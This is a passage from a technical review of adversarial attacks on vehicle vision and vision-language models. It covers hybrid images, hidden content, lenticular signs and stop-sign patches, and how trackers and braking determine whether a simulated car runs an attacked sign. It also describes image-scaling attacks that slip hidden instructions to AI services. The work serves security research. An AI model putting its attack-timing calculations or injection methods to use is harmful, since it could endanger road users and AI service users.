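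There may also be a limit to how coarse a working pattern can be. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* built patches from cells of uniform colour, so that a distant camera would lose less of the pattern when it averaged neighbouring colours. In digital tests against a person detector, patches with fewer than about 1,000 cells had little effect. A square patch with 1,000 cells has about 32 along each side, so a camera needs at least 32 pixels across the patch to record them separately. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a patch 50 cm wide spans fewer than 32 pixels beyond about 31 m. The Full-Distance pattern was also 50 cm wide and still worked at 38 m, so the limit evidently depends on the detector and on how the search simulates distance.

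The same study displayed its patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures and moved the camera from 2 m to 9 m. The patches generally became less effective with distance, but at some distances the effect jumped sharply, which the researchers suspected was due to lighting and losses in the camera. The detector's confidence in figures without a patch also fell as the camera moved back. Because of such jumps, even an attacker who knew the camera would find it hard to predict where a distance-dependent sign changes class.

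## Hybrid images and images that change when shrunk

Some pictures also look different to people at different distances. In a hybrid image, the coarse shapes come from one picture and the fine detail from another, so a viewer sees the first picture from across a room and the second from close up. Philippe Schyns and Aude Oliva developed such images in the 1990s to study human vision. Making one only requires filtering the two pictures and adding the results, with no access to any model. If models classify hybrid images roughly as people do, a hybrid road sign would be the easiest way to produce an image that changes class with distance.

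### Adding two pictures

Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, build the hybrid H from two pictures I₁ and I₂:

H = G₁ · I₁ + (1 − G₂) · I₂

The formula applies to the pictures' spatial frequencies. G₁ is a filter, a number between 0 and 1 for each frequency, that keeps the low frequencies of the first picture. The factor 1 − G₂ keeps the high frequencies of the second. Both filters are bell-shaped curves, and the cutoff c is the frequency at which a curve has fallen to one half. At a frequency of u cycles across the image, this gives

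G(u) = 2^(−(u/c)²)

One of their examples has cutoffs at 16 and 48 cycles. The table applies these cutoffs to the 0.75 m sign from the earlier examples, seen by a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. The last column gives the greatest distance at which the camera has enough pixels to resolve each frequency.

| Cycles across the sign | Kept from the first picture | Kept from the second picture | Camera can record it within |
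|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84% | 2% | 94 m |
| 16 | 50% | 7% | 47 m |
| 28 | 12% | 21% | 27 m |
| 48 | 0.2% | 50% | 16 m |
| 75 | 0% | 82% | 10 m |

Both pictures are weak between the two cutoffs, and this gap makes the hybrid less ambiguous from close up. Oliva and colleagues made two hybrids of an angry man and a stern woman. The one with a gap looks like the woman from close up and the man from far away, while the one whose filters overlap looks ambiguous from close up. Adding two unfiltered pictures, as in a double exposure, gives a mixture at every distance. The distance at which a hybrid switches depends on its cutoffs and its size, so a print twice as large switches twice as far away.

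Up close, people stop noticing the coarse shapes because they group the sharp edges into an object and take the leftover blobs for shadow or noise. This works best when the two pictures line up. In a hybrid of a cheetah and a tiger, the tiger hides the cheetah only if their heads, eyes and mouths are aligned. *Diffusion Illusions* (2023) notes that the best results require manual alignment. Two speed limit signs would line up well because they share an outline, but Oliva and colleagues warn that symmetrical coarse pictures are hard to hide, and most road signs have a symmetrical outline.

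"Hybrid Images" describes a "private font" that people could read from less than a metre away but not from two metres. The effect depended on a coarse, text-like texture that masked the fine lettering. Without it, the same lettering stayed legible from much farther away.

Other researchers have found practical uses for hybrids. *Hybrid-Image Visualizations* describes wall displays that show an overview from a distance and details up close. *IllusionPIN* (2017) uses hybrid keypads to protect a PIN from onlookers. To predict what an onlooker can read, it treats distance as a filter that removes high frequencies, an idea that Loftus and colleagues had tested on face recognition. People perform a given task equally well with the filtered picture and with the original seen from a distance, though the two don't look identical.

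### Which picture a model reports

*CNNs and Transformers Perceive Hybrid Images Similar to Humans* (Borji, 2022) was the first large test of hybrid images on models. Borji took ten photographs of each of ten kinds of fruit and blended every photograph with every photograph of the other kinds, at seven cutoffs. Six image classifiers, all now old, labelled the resulting 63,000 hybrids. As the cutoff changed, the classifiers reported one fruit less often and the other more often, until the second overtook the first. A few pairs, such as orange and lemon, were exceptions.

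Borji reports that the coarse picture dominates at low cutoffs, the reverse of what the formula suggests, since a higher cutoff gives the coarse picture more detail. The most likely explanation is that Borji's numbers, from 1 to 19, measure the width of the blur, so a larger number means a lower cutoff frequency. The title's comparison with humans is based on Borji's own impression of the images, because the study didn't measure what other people saw.

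A study from November 2026 has measurements for both people and recent models. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, made hybrids 448 pixels wide from photographs of 16 kinds of object, including stop signs. Each model chose the best description from a list of all 16. The filters cut off sharply, with no gap, and the researchers gave the cutoff as a fraction of the highest frequency the image can hold, which is 224 cycles. Four open models with 12 billion parameters or fewer gave these results:

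| Cutoff | Cycles across the image | Answers naming the coarse picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 | at most 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 34 | 42.1% to 60.4% |
| 0.3 | 67 | 92.7% to 96.4% |
| 0.5 and above | 112 and above | at least 99.9% |

Moving the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.3 therefore reverses the answer for nearly every image and every model. The models differed substantially only at 0.15. At that cutoff, people chose the coarse picture in 79.5% of cases, more often than any model, but they viewed the images on small phone screens, which favour the coarse picture.

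For a road sign, the fraction changes as the car approaches. If the cutoff is at c cycles and the sign is n pixels wide, then

cutoff as a fraction = c / (n/2) = 2 · c · Z / (f · w)

where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels and w the width of the sign. The fraction falls in proportion to the distance, so for the example sign it takes the whole approach from 60 m to 10 m to go from 0.3 to 0.05. The cutoff would have to be at 3.75 cycles. The far picture would then contain about as much detail as an image seven or eight pixels wide, which is hardly enough to tell one speed limit from another. With a more legible cutoff at 16 cycles, the fraction is still 0.21 at 10 m, where these models would probably favour the coarse picture.

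This calculation assumes that the fraction matters, rather than the number of cycles. Gavrikov and colleagues used images of only one size, so the number of cycles could matter instead, and 16 cycles is close to the setting at which the models' answers almost always matched the fine picture. Someone would have to test hybrids at several sizes to find out. An optimised perturbation has an advantage here because its fine part has to change the model's answer but doesn't have to look like a second sign.

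A model's settings can also change its answer for the same image. Vision-language models convert an image into tokens, lists of numbers that each describe a small region. One of the four models, Gemma-4-E4B, lets the user limit the number of tokens. At the default limit of 1,120, it identified the coarse picture in 42.1% of cases. At a limit of 70, when each token covers about 16 times the area, it did so in 80.5%. Two cars with different software could therefore identify different pictures in the same image from the same place.

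The switch can't be predicted from the model's confidence. At every token limit, Gemma-4-E4B gave one of the two pictures an average of about 98% of their combined probability, even when it chose each picture for about half the images in the set. When asked for a one-sentence caption instead, the four models rarely mentioned both pictures.

### Hidden content that models miss

Image generators can hide a word or an object in the coarse light and shade of an ordinary scene, such as a street whose dark and bright areas form letters. People can see it by squinting or stepping back. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested 11 vision-language models on 112 such images made for the study, half with hidden text and half with hidden objects. At full size, with either side between 512 and 1,440 pixels, no model found more than 5.36% of the hidden text or of the hidden objects. When told what was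 hidden and asked whether it was there, no model found more than 10.71% of either.

After Li and colleagues shrank the images to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models found 91% to 100%. The paper's abstract gives over 99%, which only some models reached. Changing brightness and contrast to imitate squinting almost never helped, but the researchers tried this on only one image.

In *SMSP* (March 2026), Tu, Yang and colleagues reported a larger test with hidden digits, letters and Chinese characters. They hid the characters in realistic scenes or in noise textures such as gratings, and also showed the images to ten people. Their remedy is to filter out high frequencies and shrink the picture, at three strengths, then give the model all three versions along with the original. The table shows the share of characters or strings each model identified before and after this treatment. Newer versions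 have since replaced these models.

| | Noise, original only | Noise, with remedy | Scenes, original only | Scenes, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3% | 62.9% | 3.3% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 58.6% | 3.5% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 73.8% | 5.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.7% | 87.3% | 3.8% | 77.2% |
| People | 99.5% | – | 99.0% | – |

Shrinking a picture helps a model read a hidden letter. Suppose one stroke of the letter is 140 pixels wide and the model divides the picture into patches 14 pixels wide. The stroke spans ten patches, each full of windows, leaves or bricks, and differs from its surroundings only in average brightness. Shrinking the picture tenfold fits the stroke into one patch and blends the small details into a single shade, making the letter the sharpest thing in the picture.

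Tu and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. They measured a standard image encoder's attention, meaning which regions most influence its output. In the original pictures, 59.6% of the regions with the most attention lay on the hidden characters. The share rose to 73.7% when they removed high frequencies and to 88.3% when they also shrank the picture. Li and colleagues attribute the effect to redundancy, because they counted about 1,000 nearly identical tokens in a large image and about 10 in a small one. This evidence is weaker, since a small image generally produces fewer tokens anyway.

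No single amount of filtering and shrinking worked for characters of every size. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest setting revealed 76.1% of the large characters but only 47.0% of the small ones, while the mildest revealed 15.1% of the large and 88.0% of the small. Filtering or shrinking alone was nearly enough for medium and small characters, but large ones needed both. The remedy also depended on keeping the original picture, because without it accuracy on a set of ordinary questions about images fell from 47.5% to 5.0%.

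These models' preference for fine detail is compatible with the hybrid test, in which models often chose the coarse picture. The filters that revealed hidden characters kept only the lowest 1.2% to 5% of frequencies, a range in which the four models in the hybrid test also ignored the coarse picture.

An image with hidden content is in effect distance-dependent, since a model recognizes an ordinary scene at full size and a hidden word when the picture is small. But the sizes at which this happens don't suit a road. The example sign grows from 32 pixels wide at 47 m to 128 pixels at 12 m, and doesn't reach 512 pixels until the car is 3 m away. A car would probably recognize the hidden content for most of the approach and switch to the ordinary scene too late for the change to matter. All of these tests used digital files, and the models received the picture alone, without a road around it.

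### Files that change when software shrinks them

An image-scaling attack also makes a picture change when it shrinks, but for a different reason. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, a 2025 report from the security company Trail of Bits, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but contain written instructions once software shrinks them. Several commercial AI services shrank uploads before passing them to the model, which then followed instructions the user had never seen.

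The cause is the way software picks the new pixels. The simplest method keeps some pixels and skips the rest. Take a row of eight pixels, with 2 for white and 0 for black:

2, 2, 2, 0, 2, 2, 2, 0

Keeping every fourth pixel gives 0, 0, which is black. Averaging each group of four gives 1.5, 1.5, a light grey close to what a person sees in the original. Other common methods take a weighted average of 4 or 16 neighbouring pixels. If software shrinks a picture eightfold in each direction, each new pixel replaces 64 old ones, so versions of these methods that don't blur the picture first still leave most of the old pixels unused. Someone who controls the few pixels that are used can control the small picture.

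Programs choose and weight pixels differently when they shrink an image, so such an attack has to match the exact method in use. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the picture that the model receives. Its main advice is that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

A printed sign gives an attacker much less control, because the attacker chooses the ink but the camera produces the pixels. Blur makes it hard to produce a single dark pixel surrounded by white ones, and that pixel would also have to land in the right place. At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, a sign 20 m away grows from 75 to about 81 pixels between frames, so its edges move roughly 3 pixels relative to its centre. A pattern that lined up with the pixels kept when one frame is shrunk would miss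 those kept in the next.

Software that skips pixels could still turn fine stripes on a sign into false coarse ones, but the attacker would have little control over how they looked. Hybrid images survive a lens much better because they rely on averaging, which the lens, the sensor and careful shrinking software all do. An attacker who wanted to use a true scaling attack on a car would have to insert a file between the camera and the model, and anyone with that much access could change the picture directly.

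### A sign that changes with the viewing angle

Some objects, such as the wire sculptures in *Diffusion Illusions*, form a different picture from each side. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to road signs using lenticular printing, the technique behind postcards whose picture changes when tilted. The printer cuts two pictures into narrow strips and alternates them under a sheet of ribbed plastic. Each rib acts as a lens that shows one set of strips from some angles and the other set from other angles.

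The researchers made three such signs, one of which changed from "turn left" to "turn right". They photographed the signs indoors with a phone from 1.9 m away, at heights of 1.5 m, 0.8 m and 0.5 m. Each sign showed one picture from the highest position and the other from the two lower ones, and a sign classifier identified each visible picture with a confidence of 1.0. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that training a model on adversarial examples is no defence, because the classifier correctly identified the sign in each photograph.

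Their idea was that a driver would see one sign while the car's camera recorded another. With their lenses, the two lines of sight have to differ by at least 12.5 degrees. Moving a phone up and down by a metre easily achieves this indoors, but it is much harder in a car. If the camera sits behind the windscreen half a metre from the driver's eyes, the difference is only 1.4 degrees when the sign is 20 m away and reaches 12.5 degrees only at about 2.3 m. The driver and the camera would therefore get the same picture for nearly the whole approach.

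The car's approach changes the viewing angle more than the camera's position does. A sign 3 m to the side of the car's path is 3 degrees off the direction of travel at 60 m and 17 degrees at 10 m. A lenticular sign that responds to sideways movement could therefore change as the car approaches, without any optimised pattern. The researchers didn't test this, and they treated a change visible to the driver as something the attacker should avoid. They suggested mounting the sign at the driver's eye level on a flat road, so that the vertical angle stays the same.

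### What the driver would notice

A hybrid sign also changes for the driver, but not necessarily at the same moment as for the car. A person with normal eyesight can make out about 30 cycles per degree. For the hybrid with an upper cutoff of 48 cycles, the table compares this limit with the sampling limits of the cameras in the earlier examples.

| Viewer | Finest detail, cycles per degree | Can record 48 cycles on the sign within |
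|---|---|---|
| General Motors camera, focal length 4,640 pixels | 40 | 36 m |
| Driver | 30 | 27 m |
| Camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels | 17 | 16 m |
| The same camera, frame shrunk from 1,920 to 640 pixels | 6 | 5 m |

At 50 km/h, the driver could begin to see the second sign about 0.8 seconds before the 2,000-pixel camera could record it, and 1.6 seconds before it could appear in the shrunken frame. With the General Motors camera, the car could instead respond to the second sign about 0.7 seconds before the driver could see it. These are best cases for both the driver and the camera, because blur and low contrast delay the change.

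It is harder to predict whether drivers would notice. Oliva and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which people named the coarse picture after seeing a hybrid for 30 milliseconds and the fine picture after seeing one for 150 milliseconds, without realising that there were two. A driver has several seconds and sees the sign grow, so the change could attract attention, but someone who glances only once may read one version with full confidence and never see the other.

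If an optimised perturbation works as intended, the model's classification changes with distance while the driver still reads "stop" throughout, perhaps on a sign with some odd stickers. A driver supervising an assisted car would learn of the change only from the dashboard or from what the car did next. A driverless car may have nobody inside to notice either kind of change. Other drivers and pedestrians could still report a hybrid or lenticular sign because it would look wrong to them too, but a stop sign with a few stickers on it could stay up much longer.

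## Simulated cars approaching attacked stop signs

Two studies found that a simulated car can miss a stop sign in most camera frames and still stop at the line. They tested published attacks on complete driving software, in which a tracker, a planner and a controller acted on the detector's output. The signs in both studies had patterns meant to hide them from the detector, and none was designed to be classified as one thing from far away and another up close. But the studies describe how detection varied with distance and when the software brakes, which is enough to estimate what a car would do if a sign changed class during its approach.

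### Signs that disappeared too late

Shen and colleagues noticed in their 2022 survey that researchers had published many stop-sign attacks without checking whether a car would run the sign. They built a test platform around a driving simulator and tried three hiding attacks: ShapeShifter against Faster R-CNN, RP2 against YOLOv2, and the pattern by Zhao and colleagues against YOLOv3. They could not reproduce the last one, so they simulated its effect by randomly deleting detections at the rates Zhao and colleagues had published for each distance.

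The simulated car drove along a straight city street at 10 to 30 mph (16 to 48 km/h), and its software processed 20 frames per second. Four rules decided what happened at the sign:

- The tracker starts a track once the detector has found the sign in four frames.
- It deletes the track after 40 missed frames in a row, which takes two seconds.
- The planner starts to brake when the distance to a tracked sign equals the distance the car needs to stop at a gentle 3.4 m/s².
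- If the track disappears while the car is below its normal speed, the planner speeds up again.

Within 10 m, Faster R-CNN missed the ShapeShifter sign in more than 90% of frames at every speed. But the car ran the stop line only at 10 mph, and it stopped in every run from 15 to 30 mph. The other two attacks never caused a violation. With a version of the software that could also find the stop sign on its map, the car stopped for the ShapeShifter sign even at 10 mph.

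The attacks worked best at close range, and by then the tracker already had the sign. To delete the track, an attack has to hide the sign for two seconds without a break. The car covers 9 m in that time at 10 mph and 27 m at 30 mph. One detection restarts the count, so a high success rate per frame may achieve nothing. If the detector misses each frame independently with probability p, the chance that it misses 40 particular frames in a row is p⁴⁰:

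| Share of frames missed | Chance of missing 40 in a row |
|---|---|
| 98% | 45% |
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 71% | about 1 in 900,000 |

Real misses are not independent, because consecutive frames look nearly the same, and a detector that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. A real attack could therefore delete a track more often than this formula predicts.

To check the simulator, the researchers also drove a real car towards a printed ShapeShifter sign 20 times at 10 mph. The detector's confidence during these approaches had an average correlation of 0.75 with its confidence in the simulation. This supports the simulated detections, but the real car's software did not act on the detector's output.

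### High success rates and no violations

Several of the same researchers then ran a larger test, reported in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023). They printed full-sized attacked stop signs and set them up beside a real road. They filmed each sign with a phone from the driving lane, in nine distance ranges between 45 m and 4 m, and ran the detectors on at least 400 frames per range. In the simulator, they then deleted detections at random at the measured rates. The tracker was similar to the earlier one, the planner came from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and the speed controller came from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. The car approached at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h), ten times for each combination.

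The table gives the share of frames in which three of the detectors found the sign. FTE is an attack from 2022.

| Distance | YOLOv2, clean | YOLOv2, RP2 | YOLOv3, clean | YOLOv3, Zhao and colleagues | YOLOv5, clean | YOLOv5, FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 91% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71% | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
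| 15–20 m | 31% | 35% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0% | 80% | 38% | 99% | 88% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 89% | 48% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 52% | 4% |
| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line, even though the detector missed the sign in many frames. Averaged over the nine ranges, the attack success rate measured by missed frames was 71.2% for RP2, 53.1% for the pattern by Zhao and colleagues, and 41.0% for FTE on YOLOv5.

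Those averages overstate the attacks' effect because they include frames in which the detector would have missed a clean sign too. By the same calculation, YOLOv2 missed the clean sign in 66.4% of frames, so RP2 added only about five percentage points. Between 10 m and 20 m, YOLOv2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. YOLOv5 missed the clean sign in 26.0% of frames, so FTE added 15 percentage points.

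Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of violations to the car's short braking distance. Their car could brake at 6 m/s², so it needed about 15 m to stop from 30 mph. Between 15 m and 20 m away, YOLOv3 still detected Zhao and colleagues' sign in 90.4% of frames, and the tracker was tracking it in time for the car to stop.

The result depends on hard braking. A further test, with FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph, used the tracker settings of two open driving systems, which delete a track after only five or six missed frames. With braking at 6 m/s², the car still never ran the stop sign. At 3.4 m/s², it ran the sign in 20% of runs with one system's settings and 50% with the other's. A car that brakes this gently needs 36 m to stop from 35 mph. Beyond 35 m, YOLOv5 detected even the clean sign in at most a quarter of frames, so the car might have run some clean signs as well.

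The finding doesn't extend to pedestrians, although the paper's abstract reads as if no earlier attack had any effect on a whole system. An unmodified adversarial T-shirt from 2020 made the simulated car hit the pedestrian wearing it in 47% of runs on average.

### Hiding the sign before the car has to brake

Wang and colleagues then made new signs with SysAdv, a method that accounts for the car's movement. Earlier searches gave every size of the sign in the image equal weight. But when a car approaches at a steady speed, the sign appears small for much longer than it appears large. The 0.75 m sign from the earlier examples takes 30 m of driving to grow from 25 to 50 pixels, but only 7.5 m to grow from 100 to 200. SysAdv therefore gives more weight to smaller sizes. It also concentrates on the distances from the farthest point of detection to the braking distance. Closer than that, the car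 can't stop in time even if it detects the sign, so hiding it doesn't help the attacker.

The new signs were much harder to detect at those distances. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, before and after the change:

| Distance | YOLOv3, FTE | YOLOv3, with SysAdv | YOLOv5, FTE | YOLOv5, with SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 35% | 0% | 4% |
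| 15–20 m | 13% | 94% | 0% | 47% |
| 20–25 m | 57% | 99% | 12% | 93% |
| 25–30 m | 99% | 100% | 52% | 100% |

The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. Neither change alone raised it above 30%. With YOLOv5, the car ran the stop sign in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. The 25 mph result required a version with an extra smoothness term. With YOLOv3, the car ran the sign in 40% of runs at 25 mph and 100% at 30 mph. With YOLOv2, it did so in every run at 25 mph.

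The average covers only combinations in which the car always stopped for a clean sign, which excluded YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph. But another table in the paper reports no violations with clean signs at any of the three speeds, so it is unclear how often the car failed to stop without an attack.

A rough calculation accounts for the 80% figure. At 30 mph, the car takes about seven frames to get from 20 m to 15 m, the last point at which it can stop. YOLOv5 detects the sign in 53% of those frames. If the tracker needs four detections in a row to start a track, as in most of the tested settings, the chance of getting them is about 19%, so the car would miss the stop in about 81% of runs. An attack that hides a sign in only half the frames can therefore succeed if those frames come just before the car has to brake and the tracker has not yet recorded the sign.

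All of these attacks required full access to the detector, and the detectors are now old. The violations happened only in simulation, which is common in the field. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and named limited real-world testing as one of the main gaps.

### How hard a late reading makes the car brake

A car at speed v that first reads a stop sign at distance d, and starts to brake after a delay τ, needs a deceleration of

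a = v² / ( 2 · (d − v · τ) )

to stop level with the sign. The table works this out for 30 mph, or 13.4 m/s. A delay of 0.2 seconds is the time a tracker needs to collect four frames at 20 frames per second. Half a second leaves some time for planning and for the brakes to respond.

| First correct reading | No delay | 0.2 s delay | 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 2.2 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² |
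| 30 m | 3.0 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² |
| 20 m | 4.5 m/s² | 5.2 m/s² | 6.8 m/s² |
| 15 m | 6.0 m/s² | 7.3 m/s² | 10.8 m/s² |
| 10 m | 9.0 m/s² | 12.3 m/s² | 27 m/s² |

Tyres on dry asphalt typically allow braking at 7 to 9 m/s², and less in the wet. A car that first recognises the sign at 15 m can therefore stop in time if it brakes at once, but not if braking starts half a second later. Braking at 8 m/s² after that delay, it would cross the stop line at 6.9 m/s, about 15 mph.

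The next three subsections describe the car's behaviour as inferred from the trackers, planners and braking distances above, because no test of a sign with two chosen classes is available. They use measurements where a tested sign happened to behave similarly.

### Correct from far away, wrong from close up

In this case the tracker records a stop sign early and the planner starts to brake normally. What happens next depends on how long the software keeps the sign in memory.

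In the software that Shen and colleagues tested, the track survives for two seconds after the last detection. The car therefore completes its stop only if the last detection comes less than two seconds before it would come to rest. When a car braking at 3.4 m/s² is two seconds from rest, its distance from the line is

½ · 3.4 · 2² = 6.8 m

If the sign's predicted class changes from "stop" to something else farther away than that, the track ends while the car is still moving, and the planner speeds up again. At 30 mph, for example, the car starts braking about 26 m before the line. If the class changed at that moment, the car would slow to about 15 mph, lose the track about 6 m from the line and accelerate across it.

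At 20 mph and above, Faster R-CNN missed the ShapeShifter sign in nearly every frame within 10 m, but the car still stopped. These results fit the estimate above only if we assume the stop line was at least 3 m in front of the sign.

A tracker that drops a sign after six missed frames would give almost no protection by itself. But the camera used by Wang and colleagues cannot see the stop line in the last 4 m, even without an attack. Software with such a short memory must therefore commit to the stop in some other way, or it would also fail at clean signs. Once the planner has committed, a late change of class should make no difference. Some production cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it, which is called spatial memorisation.

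One printed patch tested outdoors began to work only as the camera got closer, although nobody designed it to do so. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) stuck a SysAdv patch on a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 m away. The patch had no effect on an ordinary YOLO detector between 20 m and 12 m, because the camera could not record enough of the pattern. It then worked in 78% of frames between 12 m and 8 m, in all frames between 8 m and 4 m, and in 46% of frames closer than 4 m.

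A car braking at 3.4 m/s² to stop at a line level with that sign would take about 0.6 seconds, or 13 frames, to get from 8 m to 4 m. A tracker that drops a sign after 40 missed detections would still keep it over that stretch, but one that drops a sign after six would lose it.

Wu and colleagues also simulated stops at 20 to 40 km/h. Their car began stopping after it detected the sign in three frames within a short time. It always stopped safely for a clean sign, but with the patch and no defence, it missed more stops at higher speeds. In one variant of the test, it missed over half at 40 km/h.

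In those missed stops, the detector probably didn't classify the sign correctly from far away. A car at 40 km/h takes 14 frames to get from 20 m to 12 m, more than enough for three detections. The simulated patch must have worked from farther away than the printed one, or the detector must have found the simulated sign later.

A sign that changes to another class could be more dangerous than one that disappears. Trackers tolerate missing detections, but a box labelled "speed limit 45" in the same place still counts as a detection. A tracker that updates the label of its existing track could relabel the stop sign within a few frames and skip the two-second grace period. One that starts a separate track for each class would briefly report both signs, and a cautious planner would obey the stop sign. Neither of the two simulation studies tested this.

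### Wrong from far away, correct from close up

Here the tracker has no stored stop sign detection when the planner needs one. Once the sign's apparent class changes, the detector identifies it correctly, but the software receives that detection too late.

The SysAdv signs are good evidence for this case because detectors missed them from far away but detected them up close. YOLOv5 detected its sign in every frame between 5 m and 10 m, but at 35 mph the simulated car crossed the stop line without stopping every time. At that speed, it needed about 20 m to stop, even with hard braking.

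The toy sign with 25 cycles of stripes changed class at about 21 m. If its near class were "stop", a car at 30 mph with a half-second delay would have to brake at 6.3 m/s², which is hard but possible on a dry road. At 35 mph it would have to brake at 9.3 m/s². With the blurrier camera, the same sign changed class at about 15 m, too close for even the slower car to stop in time. The same printed sign could therefore make one car brake hard and another cross the stop line.

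The planner also has to decide what to do when the car can't stop at the line. Always braking at 3.4 m/s² would be a poor choice. A car that began braking at 30 mph, 12.3 m from the line, after four frames of detection, would stop 14 m beyond the line, possibly in the middle of the junction. Braking harder would shorten that distance but increase the risk of being hit from behind. Driving on at a steady speed might be safer if the junction is clear, but the car would have to know that it is.

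The class chosen for the far view also matters, because the car may accelerate if it first reads the sign as a higher speed limit. Accelerating at 1.5 m/s² for two seconds would take it from 30 to 37 mph and raise the deceleration needed to stop within 15 m from 6.0 to 9.0 m/s², assuming it brakes without delay. A majority vote over the whole approach would delay the correct reading further, as in the earlier example.

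### Harmless from far away, alarming from close up

An attacker might instead want a car to brake for no reason. The object could look like an advertisement or an ordinary sign to the model from far away and like a stop sign from close up. The tracker would start a new track after a few frames, and the planner would receive a stop sign well inside the car's normal braking distance.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* describes simulated drives towards several objects that a detector mistakes for stop signs, with ten runs for each. An older false stop sign, which YOLOv3 recognised only from about 15 m, never made the car stop. The paper's own design, which YOLOv3 recognised from 30 m, made it stop every time. The researchers attribute the difference to the time available for a decision.

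So a false stop sign that appears late may fail for the same reason as a real one that is read late. But the test counted an attack as successful only if the car stopped completely. A car at 30 mph that brakes at 3.4 m/s² from 12.3 m away would still be going 22 mph as it passed the sign, and the car behind would have to respond to the braking.

Hard braking would be much more dangerous. Suppose the car brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 mph, and another car follows one second behind. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide at about 10 m/s (23 mph). With a two-second gap, the second car stops in time. A planner would probably brake this hard for a pedestrian, not for a stop sign detected late, so a false pedestrian close to the car may be the more serious version of this attack.

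### Driving models without a separate tracker

The cars discussed so far ran modular software with a separate tracker. In an end-to-end model, one network does the whole job, so there may be no record of a sign for a tracker to keep. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that printed or displayed patterns can change what such models do, but none of the tests used a sign that changes class with distance.

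*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested TCP, NEAT and Rails, three systems that each combine a neural network with ordinary control software, in the CARLA driving simulator. A patch on the road stopped all three cars before they completed their routes. TCP stopped in all three trials, and a patch of random noise had no effect on it. The researchers had turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, which made the attack easier than it would be outdoors.

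Patches designed to steer the cars out of their lane failed at first because the rest of the software corrected the false paths that the networks predicted. TCP and NEAT compare the predicted path with the next point on their GPS route and use the route if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues turned this rule off, the attack on TCP succeeded, but the attack on NEAT still failed, probably because of its steering controller. A GPS route can correct a false turn but doesn't show whether the car must stop for an object ahead, which may be why the stopping attacks worked more easily.

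The paper does not mention any memory of earlier frames in the three networks. Their inputs are camera images and, depending on the system, GPS targets or commands such as "turn right". The steering controllers in TCP and NEAT use recent errors to smooth the car's movement, but they do not remember signs.

Very short disturbances can be enough to make a model of this kind fail. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) simulated blur, electromagnetic interference and false objects in the camera images of two other systems in CARLA, Transfuser and Interfuser. The driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences, fell by up to 99%. The lidar still worked normally, yet serious failures occurred even when the attack affected only some time steps. These attacks changed the whole camera image, so they were much stronger than an attacked sign by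 the road.

Vision-language driving models describe the scene in words and recommend an action. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, by putting adversarial posters on a bus shelter and a motorway billboard in simulation. They had no access to the models' inner workings. The posters made the models recommend the attacker's unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without the posters, the models gave inappropriate advice in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames.

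The posters failed at 30 m and beyond, worked best between 10 m and 25 m, and failed again closer than 5 m. A model's advice could therefore change from safe to unsafe and back during one approach, although the researchers had wanted the same unsafe answer throughout.

Fernandez and colleagues describe OmniDrive as processing each frame independently, Dolphins as keeping some context over time, and LeapVAD as using stored examples to guide its answers. The longest unbroken run of unsafe advice averaged 6.2 to 6.9 frames for OmniDrive and 7.1 to 7.8 for LeapVAD. The frames were half a second apart, so for both models these runs lasted more than three seconds on average.

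Memory therefore didn't help these models recover, and the researchers suspect that it made the errors last slightly longer. But the difference is small, and the three models differ in many other ways. LeapVAD's bank of examples is also quite unlike a tracker that remembers a particular sign. The study counted recommendations, not crashes, so it didn't measure how often a car would have hit the pedestrian.

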